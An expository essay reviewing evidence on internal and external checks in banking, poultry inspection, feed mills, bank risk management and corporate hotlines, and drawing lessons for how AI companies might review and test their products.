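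By the end of an officer's second year with a business, the ratings had become too optimistic to be of much use. Businesses rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, the best grade, once the researchers allowed for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, businesses rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1. The officers had started to report the bad news, and their ratings again separated risky borrowers from safe ones.

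The same thing happened when the officer ended up keeping the business, so expecting a successor was enough to produce it. Risk scores computed from financial data, without the officer's opinion, showed no such pattern, which suggests the officers had known about the problems all along.

Officers' concern for their careers explains much of this. An officer who downgraded a business in the third year later managed about 15% fewer businesses, but the loss was considerably larger if the officer kept quiet and a successor exposed the problem. The successor could report it in the first six months without damage to their own career, because somebody else had made the loan. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were already settled, didn't change their reports as the handover approached. Hertzberg and colleagues don't claim that three years is the best interval, and the bank would lose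 some of what its officers know about their customers if it moved them more often.

### When the successor can't check

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found the opposite at an Indian bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The officers made one-year loans to small farmers, so anyone lending in their third year could expect a successor to collect the money. Compared with earlier loans, the default rate was 10 percentage points higher for loans from an officer's last six months, 18 for the last three months and 22 for the last month. Defaults were common at this bank, where 63% of all the loans missed their due date.

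The two cases differ in what a successor could find out. The businesses in Argentina had financial statements and made regular interest payments. The Indian farmers kept no accounts, filed no tax returns and repaid everything at once after a year. A good loan officer had to judge whether a farmer was honest and had relatives who would help after a bad harvest. A successor couldn't tell whether the previous officer had looked into this, so when a loan failed, each officer could blame the other.

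Loans also did worse when an officer expected to leave before they came due but stayed long enough to collect them. Their default rate was about 15 points higher than for earlier loans. This suggests that officers were careless when they made the loans, and that the problem wasn't simply new officers being bad at collecting other people's loans, although new officers may have been careless too.

The same bank provides evidence for the Argentine result. A successor could easily look up whether a farmer had defaulted before. In their final months, departing officers were less likely than usual to lend to farmers who had defaulted, even as they became careless about everything a successor couldn't look up. The study covers only 14 branches and 44 officers, but the contrast between the two kinds of information is convincing.

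AI teams have both kinds. If an engineer saved 200 test conversations, a successor can count how often the chatbot claimed to be human, but if the engineer only tried a few questions and decided that the answers "looked fine", the successor has nothing to check. A company that moves people between products, or lets them leave soon after a launch, should therefore require them to save their tests and write down the known faults while they are still responsible for the work.

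### What made the mortgage reviewers effective

The mortgage study tested an arrangement as a whole, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The other studies help identify which parts mattered, with varying confidence.

Paying reviewers differently has the strongest support, because paying loan officers by volume led them to approve worse loans both in experiments and on the job. A fixed salary wouldn't be enough if the reviewer's promotion depended on the head of the product team. The mortgage reviewers also had a reason to care about the result, since they took the blame for excessive defaults.

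The power to refuse is almost as important. The mortgage reviewers could refuse, and did so about a fifth of the time. A reviewer at an AI company who may only list concerns is more like the Swiss credit officer who adjusts a rating, and the product team can negotiate over those concerns. The bank's understanding about acceptance rates discouraged needless refusals, but a fixed acceptance quota would be dangerous in a month when most of the products were bad.

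The consumer loans show why the person under review shouldn't control what triggers the review. The evidence for fast answers is the weakest, because the mortgage reviewers were fast but no study compared them with slow ones. Still, a two-day review of a chatbot adds little time to months of development, while a six-week wait would give the team a good reason to describe the product as low-risk.

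The need to answer quickly also limits what a reviewer can examine. A risk manager could read a mortgage file in an afternoon, but testing a new AI model for dangerous abilities takes much longer, so the reviewer would have to start well before the planned release date.

### Where a loan differs from an AI product

The bank could count the approved loans that defaulted, but it could not tell which refused applicants would have repaid. An AI company can seldom count even the faults its reviewers missed, and it will have just as much trouble as the bank did telling whether a product its reviewer blocked would have been harmless.

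The wait to discover a mistake also differs between lending and AI products. Berg had to wait two years after each loan to see whether it had defaulted, but the retailer could find its chatbot's false answers on the first day if somebody read the conversations. A recruitment tool that unfairly rejects older applicants, however, might run for years before anyone has enough data to notice.

The biggest difference between the mortgage bank and an AI company is who bears the harm from a mistake. The bank kept its loans instead of selling them to investors, so it bore the losses itself. It therefore had good reason to give its risk managers real power, and in 2009 it chose to send them more applications. When an AI product misleads or injures people, those people bear most of the harm unless a court or regulator makes the company pay. A company that expects to pay little has less reason to hire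 a strict reviewer or to listen to one.

The bank's risk managers asked whether a loan would cost the bank money, which usually meant asking whether the borrower could afford it. An AI company's reviewer who asks only whether a release will cost the company money would catch a fault likely to bring a fine, but could approve a release that hurts customers who will never trace the harm to the company.

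## Food plants: what happened when company staff took over inspection

In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture began a trial in which slaughter plant employees replaced government inspectors in picking out bad carcasses. In 2011 the department concluded that chicken from the trial plants was at least as safe as chicken from similar plants. Its data were too weak to support that conclusion, but they also don't show that the chicken became more dangerous. There is better evidence on the government's threat to name plants that did badly on its Salmonella tests. After that threat, the share of contaminated chickens fell by about half.

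### HACCP on a poultry line

The trial grew out of HACCP, a system in which a plant plans its own safety controls. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry through the rule *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996). FSIS explained in the rule that its inspectors had until then taken responsibility for "approving" many of a plant's production decisions. The plant would now make those decisions and answer for the results.

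On a chicken processing line, machines kill, scald, pluck and gut the birds. The birds then go through a wash and into a cold bath called the chiller. Here is how a plant might control one hazard on this line.

| Step | On this line | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hazard | The gutting machine can tear the intestines and spread faeces, which may carry Salmonella | Managers and food-safety staff |
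| Choose the control point | The last station before the chiller | Managers and food-safety staff |
| Set a limit | No visible faeces on any bird | FSIS, for this hazard |
| Monitor | Take ten birds off the line every hour and look them over | A line worker |
| Correct | Slow or stop the line, rewash the birds that have passed since the last clean check, adjust the machine | Line workers and their supervisor |
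| Verify | Watch the worker do the check, and test carcasses for bacteria | A supervisor, a laboratory and a government inspector |
| Record | Write down the time, the result and the correction | The line worker, with a supervisor's signature |

The worker at the control point has the best chance of catching the problem, but the seven steps don't guarantee that she can stop the line. The company decides whether she can stop it herself or has to call a supervisor, who may also be responsible for the day's output. A government inspector doesn't face that conflict between safety and output. FSIS inspectors can slow or stop the line in any plant, as the industry's Meat Institute points out in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry*.

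Neither the worker nor the inspector can see Salmonella, and a bird that looks clean may carry it. The 1996 rule therefore also limited how many carcasses could test positive for Salmonella in a laboratory, so that FSIS could judge whether a plant's controls were working without relying on the plant's paperwork.

### The pilots that began in 1998

Under traditional inspection, up to four government inspectors stood on each chicken line. Each examined up to 35 birds a minute and told the plant's employees what to trim or throw away. FSIS thought this was a poor use of the inspectors' time, because many of the defects were bruises or feathers, which don't make people ill. Plants had also come to rely on the inspectors to direct their production.

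In the pilots, plant employees sorted the carcasses first. FSIS had planned to let its inspectors move freely around the plant, but their union sued in 1998, arguing that the law required them to inspect every carcass personally. In 2000 FSIS put an inspector back at the end of each poultry line, and the court accepted this. The chicken plants were exempt from the usual limit on line speed. At 175 birds a minute, the inspector had about a third of a second for each bird, though employees had already removed the worst ones.

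An agreement with the union limited the pilots to 20 chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants. All of them had volunteered.

The pilots replaced one government check with a company check followed by a much quicker government one. This was a milder change than self-certification, since a government inspector still saw every bird and other government inspectors did checks around the plant.

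### What the evaluations could show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the early results in *Food Safety* (2001). A contractor had measured defects at 11 chicken plants under government sorting and again after employees took over. The study had no control group, and many plants had also installed antibacterial rinses and washers after the pilot began, so an improvement might have come from the chemicals. FSIS didn't require plants to train the employees who took over the sorting, although Canada and Australia had trained theirs when they made similar changes.

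The results also depended on who measured them. In the contractor's data, none of the 11 plants met all seven of the pilot's standards for visible defects. Most failed the standard for faeces, though those plants had also failed it under government sorting. The department's own inspectors found that seven of ten plants met six of the seven standards. An agency that hopes to expand a programme has a reason to prefer the more favourable figures.

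The inspectors' union sued over the pilots, but more than half of the inspectors and veterinarians GAO surveyed at pilot plants thought the new system was equal to or somewhat better than the old one for safety and quality. Most of them no longer had to stand in one place and could look at more of the plant.

In its main evaluation, published in 2011, FSIS compared the 20 pilot plants with 64 others of similar size, speed and location, and concluded that the new system would provide "equivalent, if not better" safety and quality. GAO reviewed this evaluation in *Food Safety* (2013) and found several serious problems.

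FSIS had found significantly less Salmonella in the pilot plants from 2006 to 2008, but not in the last two years it analysed. The samples came from a routine testing programme that concentrated on plants with the most positive results, so the set of plants sampled changed each year. Officials couldn't tell GAO how many plants were in each year's figures.

FSIS also had more than a decade of daily records on how well the pilot plants met the standards for visible defects. It used only the records from two periods of about two years, one at the start of the pilot and one near the end. The rest were on paper at the plants, and FSIS thought compiling them would take too much work.

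The US Department of Agriculture never finished evaluating the five turkey plants in its pilot, because there were too few of them. It still proposed a new inspection system for both chickens and turkeys. To estimate the costs and savings, it applied the answers that 12 chicken plants gave in a 2001 survey to all 335 chicken and turkey plants operating in 2012.

At most, the data suggest that nothing went dramatically wrong at 20 volunteer plants that still had an inspector at the end of every line, but none of this shows that employees sorted badly. FSIS could have run a fairer test by choosing at random which volunteers changed over first. It could also have put marked defective carcasses on the line and counted how many the employees and the inspectors caught, as researchers did when they planted faults in code to test reviewers.

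### The 2014 system and the argument about speed

FSIS went ahead with *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014), which created the optional New Poultry Inspection System. As in the pilots, employees sort the birds before a single inspector sees them. But after reading public comments, FSIS kept the speed limit at 140 birds a minute and allowed only the 20 pilot plants to run at 175. GAO also noted that FSIS disclosed in the final rule where most of the cost figures had come from. In November 2014 FSIS finished a more thorough evaluation of the five hog plants, using more years of data, and found their safety comparable to that of other plants. It introduced an optional system for hogs in 2019.

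Later research on poultry has mostly studied line speed. From 2018 FSIS let more plants run at up to 175 birds a minute, and collected data from 97 plants over the following year. A 2021 study of these data found no significant increase in Salmonella or safety violations at the faster plants. FSIS relied on this study in *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), which proposes raising the limit to 175 for every chicken plant in the new system.

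FSIS let plants run faster only if they had acceptable Salmonella results and no recent serious violations, so the faster plants were better than average to begin with. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a badly run plant sped up. It also doesn't show whether employees sort birds as well as government inspectors, because employees did the sorting at all 97 plants.

In the Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), consumer groups and a union oppose the proposal. They point out that in 2012 FSIS itself predicted more Salmonella at higher speeds unless plants compensated in other ways. They also cite a government inspector who complained in 2018 that most of the time the lines were "running so fast it is impossible to see anything on the carcass". They attack the reputation of the 2021 study's author but don't raise the stronger objection, which is to how FSIS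 chose the faster plants.

According to the trade magazine Provisioner, the industry replies that the part of the line that would speed up is almost entirely automated and that regulators have studied the system for 25 years. Automation reduces some of the worry that hurried workers will cut carelessly, but it doesn't give the inspector more time to look, and the 25 years of study haven't produced a good comparison of employees with inspectors.

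Under the proposal, the "inspector in charge" may order a plant to slow its line when the plant loses control of its process or when nobody can inspect the birds properly. But an inspector in charge may be responsible for several plants, so the coalition also asks who could slow a line while that person is elsewhere. An AI company would have the same problem if its only reviewer with the power to stop a launch were on holiday.

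The public had until 20 April 2026 to comment on the proposal. A companion proposal, *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), would let hog plants in the 2019 system set their own line speeds as long as they keep control of their process.

FSIS has meanwhile retreated from stricter Salmonella rules. The coalition reports that in 2025 FSIS announced plans to abandon proposed Salmonella limits on raw poultry products and put off enforcing a limit for breaded stuffed chicken. In June 2026 it announced a voluntary pilot instead, which The Poultry Site describes in *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). Under the pilot, plants can measure Salmonella at many points along the line or add control points for it, and they may ask permission to test carcasses less often. For ready-to-eat meat, however, FSIS is expanding its own testing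 at deli counters after a deadly 2024 Listeria outbreak traced to Boar's Head deli meat, as Beach reports in *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (2026).

### Salmonella tests and the threat of publicity

The Salmonella tests that began under the 1996 rule provide better evidence, because FSIS did the testing and plants couldn't improve their results by filling in forms. In *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, Ollinger and Bovay used these tests to study how chicken plants responded to changes in FSIS policy.

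At first the 1996 rule seemed to work. According to one estimate cited in the article, it reduced illnesses from Salmonella in chicken by 190,000 a year between 1996 and 2000. But by 2005, 14% of chicken samples tested positive, up from 7% or 9% in 2000 (the article gives both figures). Contamination in ground beef, hogs and cattle, however, fell by about half or more.

The way FSIS set the limit helps explain this. It allowed up to 12 positives in a set of 51 carcasses, a number chosen so that a plant at the industry's baseline would pass 80% of the time. FSIS didn't reward plants for doing better. If the whole industry improved, FSIS could tighten the limit, so plants that found the limit convenient had a reason not to improve.

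Failing the Salmonella standard also had few consequences. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that FSIS couldn't shut down a plant for poor Salmonella results. About 40% of plants had no more than half the permitted number of positive results, and another 40% failed.

In 2003 FSIS suggested that it might publish each plant's results, but it withdrew the idea. In 2004 it promised closer supervision of plants that failed. In 2006 it sorted plants into three categories. Category 1 plants had no more than half the permitted number of positives, Category 2 plants had more than half but stayed within the limit, and Category 3 plants exceeded it. FSIS warned that it would favour publishing chicken plants' results unless 90% of those plants reached Category 1. In March 2008 it began naming the plants in Categories 2 and 3 on its website.

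Ollinger and Bovay analysed 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010. They compared each plant with itself over time, so lasting differences between plants, such as an old building or a demanding customer, couldn't produce the result. They also allowed for news stories about Salmonella, product recalls, prices and how well each plant carried out its sanitation and HACCP tasks. The table groups plants by their record before 2004 and shows how many percentage points the share of positive samples changed from one stage to the next.

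| Stage | Good record | Intermediate record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2004: closer supervision of failing plants | +5.8 | no clear change | −5.4 |
| From 2006: threat to publish results | −7.5 | −11.4 | −7.9 |
| From 2008: names published | −4.1 | −6.4 | no clear change |

The estimates add up to more than the actual fall because the model assumes that contamination would otherwise have kept rising. In the raw data, the average plant's positive rate stayed at about 12% from 2001 to 2006 and was between 5% and 7% from 2007 to 2010.

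The largest improvement came before FSIS had named any plants. Ollinger and Bovay conclude that most plants cleaned up to avoid being named. When FSIS published the names, only the plants with better records improved further. Ollinger and Bovay suggest that these plants sold to customers who cared about Salmonella, such as buyers with strict contracts, while some of the worst plants had customers who didn't.

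### How much of the fall came from publicity

The first row of the table is the least convincing. Ollinger and Bovay attribute the improvement at plants with poor records to closer supervision, but plants with good records got worse by about the same amount, which supervision can't easily explain. Chance can explain both changes, because some plants' records before 2004 were good or poor partly through luck. Both groups would therefore tend to move back towards the average even if FSIS had done nothing.

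*Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella*, by Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues (2017), puts the odds that a plant with poor results would improve the following year at 49 to 1. This figure has the same problem, because a plant that has just had its worst year would probably improve anyway.

The fall after 2006 is harder to explain away, because all three groups improved at once. But FSIS threatened every chicken plant at the same time, which left no unaffected chicken plants for comparison. Hog and ground-beef plants offer a partial comparison, because they faced the new categories and closer supervision but not the threat of publication. Ollinger and Bovay found no effect on them, but they consider this result only suggestive because contamination in those industries had been following a different trend.

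In 2006 FSIS also announced that it would share genetic fingerprints of Salmonella with health agencies, which made it easier to trace an outbreak back to a plant. In the earlier model this raises *q*, the chance that someone traces a violation to its source. Ollinger and Bovay think the change was small because such fingerprinting was already common. The 2017 report also notes that its model leaves out changes in customers' own standards and in recall policies. Publicity is still the best explanation for the timing, but these other pressures may have caused some of the fall.

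### From 12 positives to five

The improvement allowed FSIS to tighten the limit in July 2011, so that a plant could have at most five positives in 51 samples. This made it much harder for a bad plant to pass. If 20% of a plant's birds carry Salmonella, and each sample is an independent draw, the plant has a 79% chance of passing under the old limit and only a 4% chance under the new one. A plant with 7.5% of its birds contaminated would pass the new limit about 82% of the time.

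Yet the new limit did little to change plants' results. In *Salmonella Control in Chickens*, Ollinger, Lim and Evans divided 164 plants into five groups by their earlier results. Only the second-worst group clearly changed after 2011. Its share of positive tests fell by 3.6 percentage points, though that estimate is imprecise. The three best groups mostly met the new limit already. The worst group, which had averaged about 11% positive in earlier years, showed no significant change. The researchers point out that FSIS had no formal way to penalise a plant for failing, so some plants may have found it cheaper to fail than to improve.

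The researchers' other results are more favourable to the new limit. The gap between the worst and best groups of plants narrowed from 13.3 percentage points in 2008–09 to 2.8 in 2012–14, and they think stricter standards may have contributed. But they sorted the plants into these groups using results from 2007 to 2011, so chance alone would have narrowed the gap afterwards.

The timing of the tests mattered too. FSIS used to sample a plant over several weeks and might then not test it again for a long time. The researchers cite other work that found a further drop at poorly performing plants after 2014, when FSIS began to spread its samples more evenly. One possible reason is that managers had relaxed when they knew the year's tests were over, and more even sampling gave them less chance to do so.

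Positive tests have fallen, but it isn't clear that fewer people are getting sick. Ollinger, Lim and Evans report that infections from chicken have held steady in recent years, and the Safe Food Coalition says the burden of illness has changed little in two decades. One reason may be that a carcass counts as positive regardless of how many bacteria it carries or whether they are the kinds most likely to make people ill. People also eat a lot of chicken in parts or ground up, and contamination can spread after the carcass is tested. In the year to February 2026, about 12% of plants exceeded the limit for whole chickens, while 57% of plants making ground chicken exceeded the limit for that product.

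### Checks inside Swedish feed mills

Wierup (2023) makes a better case for company checks in *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point*, a study of Swedish animal feed mills. In late 1981, feed from one mill began to infect chickens with Salmonella. The mill repeatedly tested its finished feed and found no Salmonella, but over about seven months, 80 of the 197 flocks that ate the feed became infected. The mill finally found the bacteria inside its production line.

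Testing the finished feed failed because a few bacteria in a large batch can infect a young chick, and a sample will usually miss them. The feed industry therefore moved its checks to places where contamination collects. Under the HACCP system the industry adopted in 1991, mills that made chicken feed took weekly samples at five points, including dust from the filters and coolers. Over the next 15 years, the number of samples rose from about 4,400 a year to 10,000, while the share containing Salmonella fell from 2% to 0.3%. Infected chicken flocks fell from about 40 a year to fewer than five.

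Other changes may have helped. In 1984 the government stopped paying farmers for the infected flocks they had to destroy. Infections began to fall in 1988, before the mills formally adopted HACCP, though Wierup says the mills were already introducing it gradually. The case still shows how the two kinds of check can support each other. Routine tests on the farms revealed the outbreak after the mill's own tests had missed it. Once mills started sampling their dust, they could find the bacteria before the feed left the mill.

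The system still depended on how each company ran it. In 2004 and 2005, feed from one company's two mills infected 78 pig herds with Salmonella. The company had started buying soymeal from suppliers with a poor or unknown Salmonella record, and an inquiry found signs that it had managed its HACCP checks badly. If an AI company replaces the model underneath its product with one from a less careful supplier, checks that used to be good enough could likewise become inadequate.

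### Small businesses and paid auditors

HACCP depends on companies having people who can analyse hazards. FSIS gave slaughter and processing plants with fewer than ten employees two years longer to comply than those with 500 or more, but extra time doesn't give a plant that expertise. Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp studied small food businesses in Britain in the early 2000s. They found that owners often thought compliance meant doing what the inspector had told them on the last visit, and rarely worked out the hazards for themselves. An owner could sincerely believe that the kitchen met the legal requirements because nobody had complained about it.

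A small company that builds a product on someone else's AI model may behave the same way. A company with two engineers probably won't write a useful risk analysis from scratch, but it can run a set of test questions that a regulator or supplier has prepared. Such companies may do better with specific instructions than with the freedom to design their own controls.

Larger food companies often hire outside auditors, partly because their customers demand it. Some of these audits have missed serious problems. In 2008 an auditor paid by a peanut company rated its Georgia plant "superior" a few months before Salmonella in the plant's products caused an outbreak linked to nine deaths. In 2011 another auditor, paid by a melon packer in Colorado, gave the packer the same rating shortly before Listeria on its cantaloupes killed more than 30 people.

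These are two notorious failures among a very large number of audits, so they can't show how often auditors miss something. But the peanut case shows why detection isn't enough, because managers shipped the products even though the company had laboratory results that showed Salmonella. Better-trained workers wouldn't have helped, and neither would an auditor who didn't ask to see the results.

Illinois's new AI law forbids an auditor's fee from depending on the result of the audit. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

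### Dividing the checks for an AI product

The food evidence supports letting frontline staff do much of the detection when they can see the fault and correct it early. After every edit to the chatbot's instructions, the retailer's engineers could test whether it admits to being an AI, as a mill samples its dust. They would find the cause sooner than a reviewer who sees only the finished product. They also need permission to hold back the edit themselves.

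Someone outside the team should then test the chatbot that customers use, at times the team can't predict and with a large enough sample. If the chatbot claims to be human in 1.5% of attempts, a test of 51 questions has a 46% chance of missing it. With 200 questions, the chance is 5%.

The limit shouldn't depend on how well other companies' chatbots do, or companies will have the same reason to stay mediocre that chicken plants had. The tester should also check whether the test measures the actual harm. A chatbot might answer "are you human?" correctly every time and still leave most customers believing they are talking to a person, because they never think to ask.

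Publishing the results could put pressure on the retailer, but the chicken plants' experience suggests that publication works best on companies whose buyers care about the results. The plants feared a figure that the government had measured and that buyers could compare across plants. But the new American AI laws require companies to publish their own descriptions of their safety processes, which customers can't compare as easily.

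## Comparisons across companies: reporting lines, compliance systems and hotlines

American banks with stronger risk management did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and companies whose employees use internal hotlines more tend to face fewer lawsuits. Both findings come from comparing many companies that chose their own controls, so the controls may not have caused the better results. A cautious company will probably both hire a strong risk manager and stay out of dangerous business.

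Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 cautious companies and 100 reckless ones. Each year 2% of the cautious companies and 10% of the reckless ones have a disaster, and risk departments make no difference. If 80 of the cautious companies and 20 of the reckless ones have a strong risk department, 3.6% of companies with strong departments will have a disaster each year, compared with 8.4% of the others. A researcher who can't tell which companies are cautious would conclude that a strong department cuts the risk of disaster by more than half.

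Comparisons across companies can also understate the effect of controls. A company in a dangerous business has more reason to pay for strong controls, which will then look useless, as the mortgage reviewers in Berg's study did in the bank's raw figures.

### Scoring the risk managers

Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at 72 American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. The 72 held 78% of the assets in the American banking system at the end of 2007. The scores cover 1994 to 2009 and come mostly from the banks' public filings. They combine six measures:

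- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, or someone with an equivalent job covering the whole company;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's;
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

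Ellul and Yerramilli used a risk officer's pay as a measure of power. They left out shares and stock options, because an officer who gains from a rising share price has less reason to restrain the traders. Banks have to disclose pay only for their top five executives, so the researchers assumed that a risk officer outside that group earned slightly less than the fifth-highest-paid executive. That probably overstates the power of the weakest officers, which should make it harder to find a link between power and safety.

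They combined the measures using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together, so they didn't have to decide which measures mattered most. But the weights reflect how banks are organised rather than what prevents losses. Just before the crisis, Wells Fargo scored 1.27 and JPMorgan Chase 1.18, while Citigroup, which was larger than either, scored 0.48.

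In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. Outsiders could then no longer distinguish between the banks by checking whether they had one. They could still compare pay, because fewer than half of the banks had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives in 2009.

Ellul and Yerramilli seriously considered whether banks appointed risk managers only to satisfy their supervisors. They mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who warned senior managers about risky home loans but lacked the power to stop the lending.

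### What happened to the banks in the crisis

The main outcome was tail risk, the danger of very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli measured it as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This average was 4.7% over the whole period. They compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008.

A bank that scored one standard deviation higher than another, a fairly typical gap, had about 11% less tail risk during the crisis. Its annual share return was about nine percentage points higher, and its bad loans were lower by roughly half a percent of its assets. These comparisons adjust for size, capital and several other features, but not for a bank's general attitude to risk. Ellul and Yerramilli advise great caution about the size of the effects.

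In the 2010 draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with high scores had held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. They withdrew these findings in the later version, where neither link was statistically significant once they allowed for how differently the very largest banks behave. The score is therefore a better guide to how well a bank survived the crisis than to which investments it avoided.

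### Separating strong controls from cautious banks

Ellul and Yerramilli did more than most researchers to deal with the problem of cautious companies. They followed the banks from 1995 to 2010 and compared each bank with itself in other years, so a lasting culture of caution can't explain the result. Tail risk was about 13% lower after a bank's score rose by one standard deviation. But that is a large rise in the score, slightly more than the average increase between 1994 and 2009.

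A bank's attitude to risk can also change. After a bad year or the arrival of a more cautious chief executive, it may sell its riskiest investments and promote its risk officer at the same time. To rule out this explanation, the researchers needed a factor that would strengthen a bank's controls without reflecting its own attitude. They used the average rise in control scores among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, when many banks tightened their controls after a financial crisis in Russia and a new American banking law.

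The estimates based on this average pointed the same way but were imprecise. If controls had no effect on tail risk in the crisis, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero 5% to 10% of the time. Banks of similar size may also share supervisors, customers and investment opportunities, any of which could affect their losses directly. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes can't explain the whole result, but they think attitudes matter and are hard to separate from the effect of controls.

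Another of their findings supports this worry. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had lower scores over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen their controls more than other banks. If these banks didn't give their risk managers more power even after a near-disaster, something about how they did business probably explains both the risk and the weak controls.

It is also unclear which of the six measures mattered. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's committee separately, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with a better committee, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid officer. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither measure had a clear effect alone. A company that only paid its risk officer well would be relying on the less certain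 part of the evidence.

The loan-level evidence is stronger for a single decision, because the mortgage bank's fixed cut-offs determined who reviewed each loan. The comparison across banks adds evidence about the top of the company, which the loan records couldn't provide. But it measures losses to shareholders, and a bank could mislead thousands of customers while its share price stayed stable until somebody found out.

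### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

If the risk officer reports to the chief executive, the person who wants growth also decides what the board hears about the dangers of that growth. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether this reporting line mattered. They collected data on 372 American banks at the end of 2006 and followed their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008.

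Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and profits than the others. Those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Whether the officer sat on the executive board made no such difference, and banks lost about 38% of their market value on average in either case. Having a separate risk committee didn't clearly help either.

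The finding about reporting lines is based on very few banks, though it is popular with people who want independent risk managers. Data on reporting lines were available for only 85 of the larger banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. With groups this small, one or two unusual banks could produce much of the difference.

Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused them. But a cautious board may both ask to hear from the risk officer directly and tell the chief executive to avoid risky loans. Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid way to correct for such hidden differences, and they didn't follow reporting lines over time as Ellul and Yerramilli followed their scores. The study suggests that a direct line to the board is sensible, but it can't show how much of the benefit a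 reckless bank would get by changing only its reporting line.

The evidence on expert directors is mixed. In some of the analyses by Aebi and colleagues, banks did worse in the crisis when more of their directors had been executives at banks or insurers. But *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau and Thum, 2024) describes the pair's earlier research, which found that German banks with more competent supervisory boards had smaller losses. The banks and the measures differ, so both results could be right. Aebi and colleagues also cite a study in which American banks with more financial experts on the board took more risk and earned better returns before the crisis, then did worse in it. Directors who understand a risk may avoid it or take it more confidently.

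AI companies face the same uncertainty. An AI researcher on the board may be the only director who can follow a safety evaluation, but may also be the most eager to release the model.

### Compliance systems on paper and in use

A reporting line is one part of a compliance system, which usually also includes policies, training, a complaints procedure and some internal checking. Since 1991 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission has encouraged, and sometimes forced, businesses to set up compliance systems for competition and consumer law. In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of Australia's largest businesses about how far they had set up such systems.

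A survey like this can show which parts of a system companies have adopted. It is much weaker evidence about conduct, because a manager who reports having a training course and a complaints procedure may not know whether either has prevented a violation. The link between systems and violations could also mislead in either direction, because a careful company may adopt a full system voluntarily, while another may have one only because the regulator caught it breaking the law.

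Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, avoided both problems by directly testing one part of the system, the integrity hotline. Many companies have one. It is a phone line, website or email address where employees can report misconduct or ask for advice. Soltes sent four inquiries to each of nearly 250 companies, asking how to respond to manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination.

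A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. About a tenth didn't respond promptly. Most hotlines could therefore be reached and gave a prompt reply, but a checklist would have counted the broken ones too. A reply doesn't show that anyone would have investigated.

Researchers can test a company's hotline by submitting a report themselves. The test doesn't depend on why the company set up the hotline, because the researchers know exactly what they submitted and can see the response. It would suit the anonymous channel that Illinois will require from large AI developers. An auditor could submit a realistic concern about an upcoming model and record how long it took to reach someone who could delay the release.

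### More hotline reports, fewer lawsuits

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records of employee reports from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. They describe their results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The reports covered accounting problems, harassment, safety, theft and other misconduct, but the records didn't include names or the text of the reports.

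The data came from NAVEX Global, a company that runs hotlines for other companies. Its white paper, *Strength in Numbers* (2018), explains how the researchers measured hotline use. They looked at the number of reports per employee, how often managers opened each case file, and how much of the form the person reporting had filled in. The last two measures help distinguish a hotline that managers take seriously from one that merely receives complaints.

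| After a one-standard-deviation rise in hotline use | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% less |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, so a high count may often reflect employees' willingness to speak up rather than more misconduct. Similarly, in the earlier calculation about violations caught before release, the team with the higher count had the safer product. A manager who sets a target of zero reports could easily meet it by making employees afraid to report problems.

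But the companies that used their hotlines most also tended to be older and more profitable, the CLS Blue Sky Blog article reports. Companies used their hotlines less if they had weaker corporate governance, or if their accounts suggested that managers were making earnings look better than they were. A well-run company might face fewer lawsuits even if nobody called its hotline. The estimates allow for company size and some other influences on lawsuits, but the researchers describe their results as associations.

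NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines, tells its customers that "more internal reporting activity is always better". The evidence doesn't support "always", and NAVEX itself accepts that well-run companies may simply encourage more reporting. NAVEX also writes that companies with more internal reports later had fewer reports to a government agency, but Stubben and Welch's summary describes no association with outside reports.

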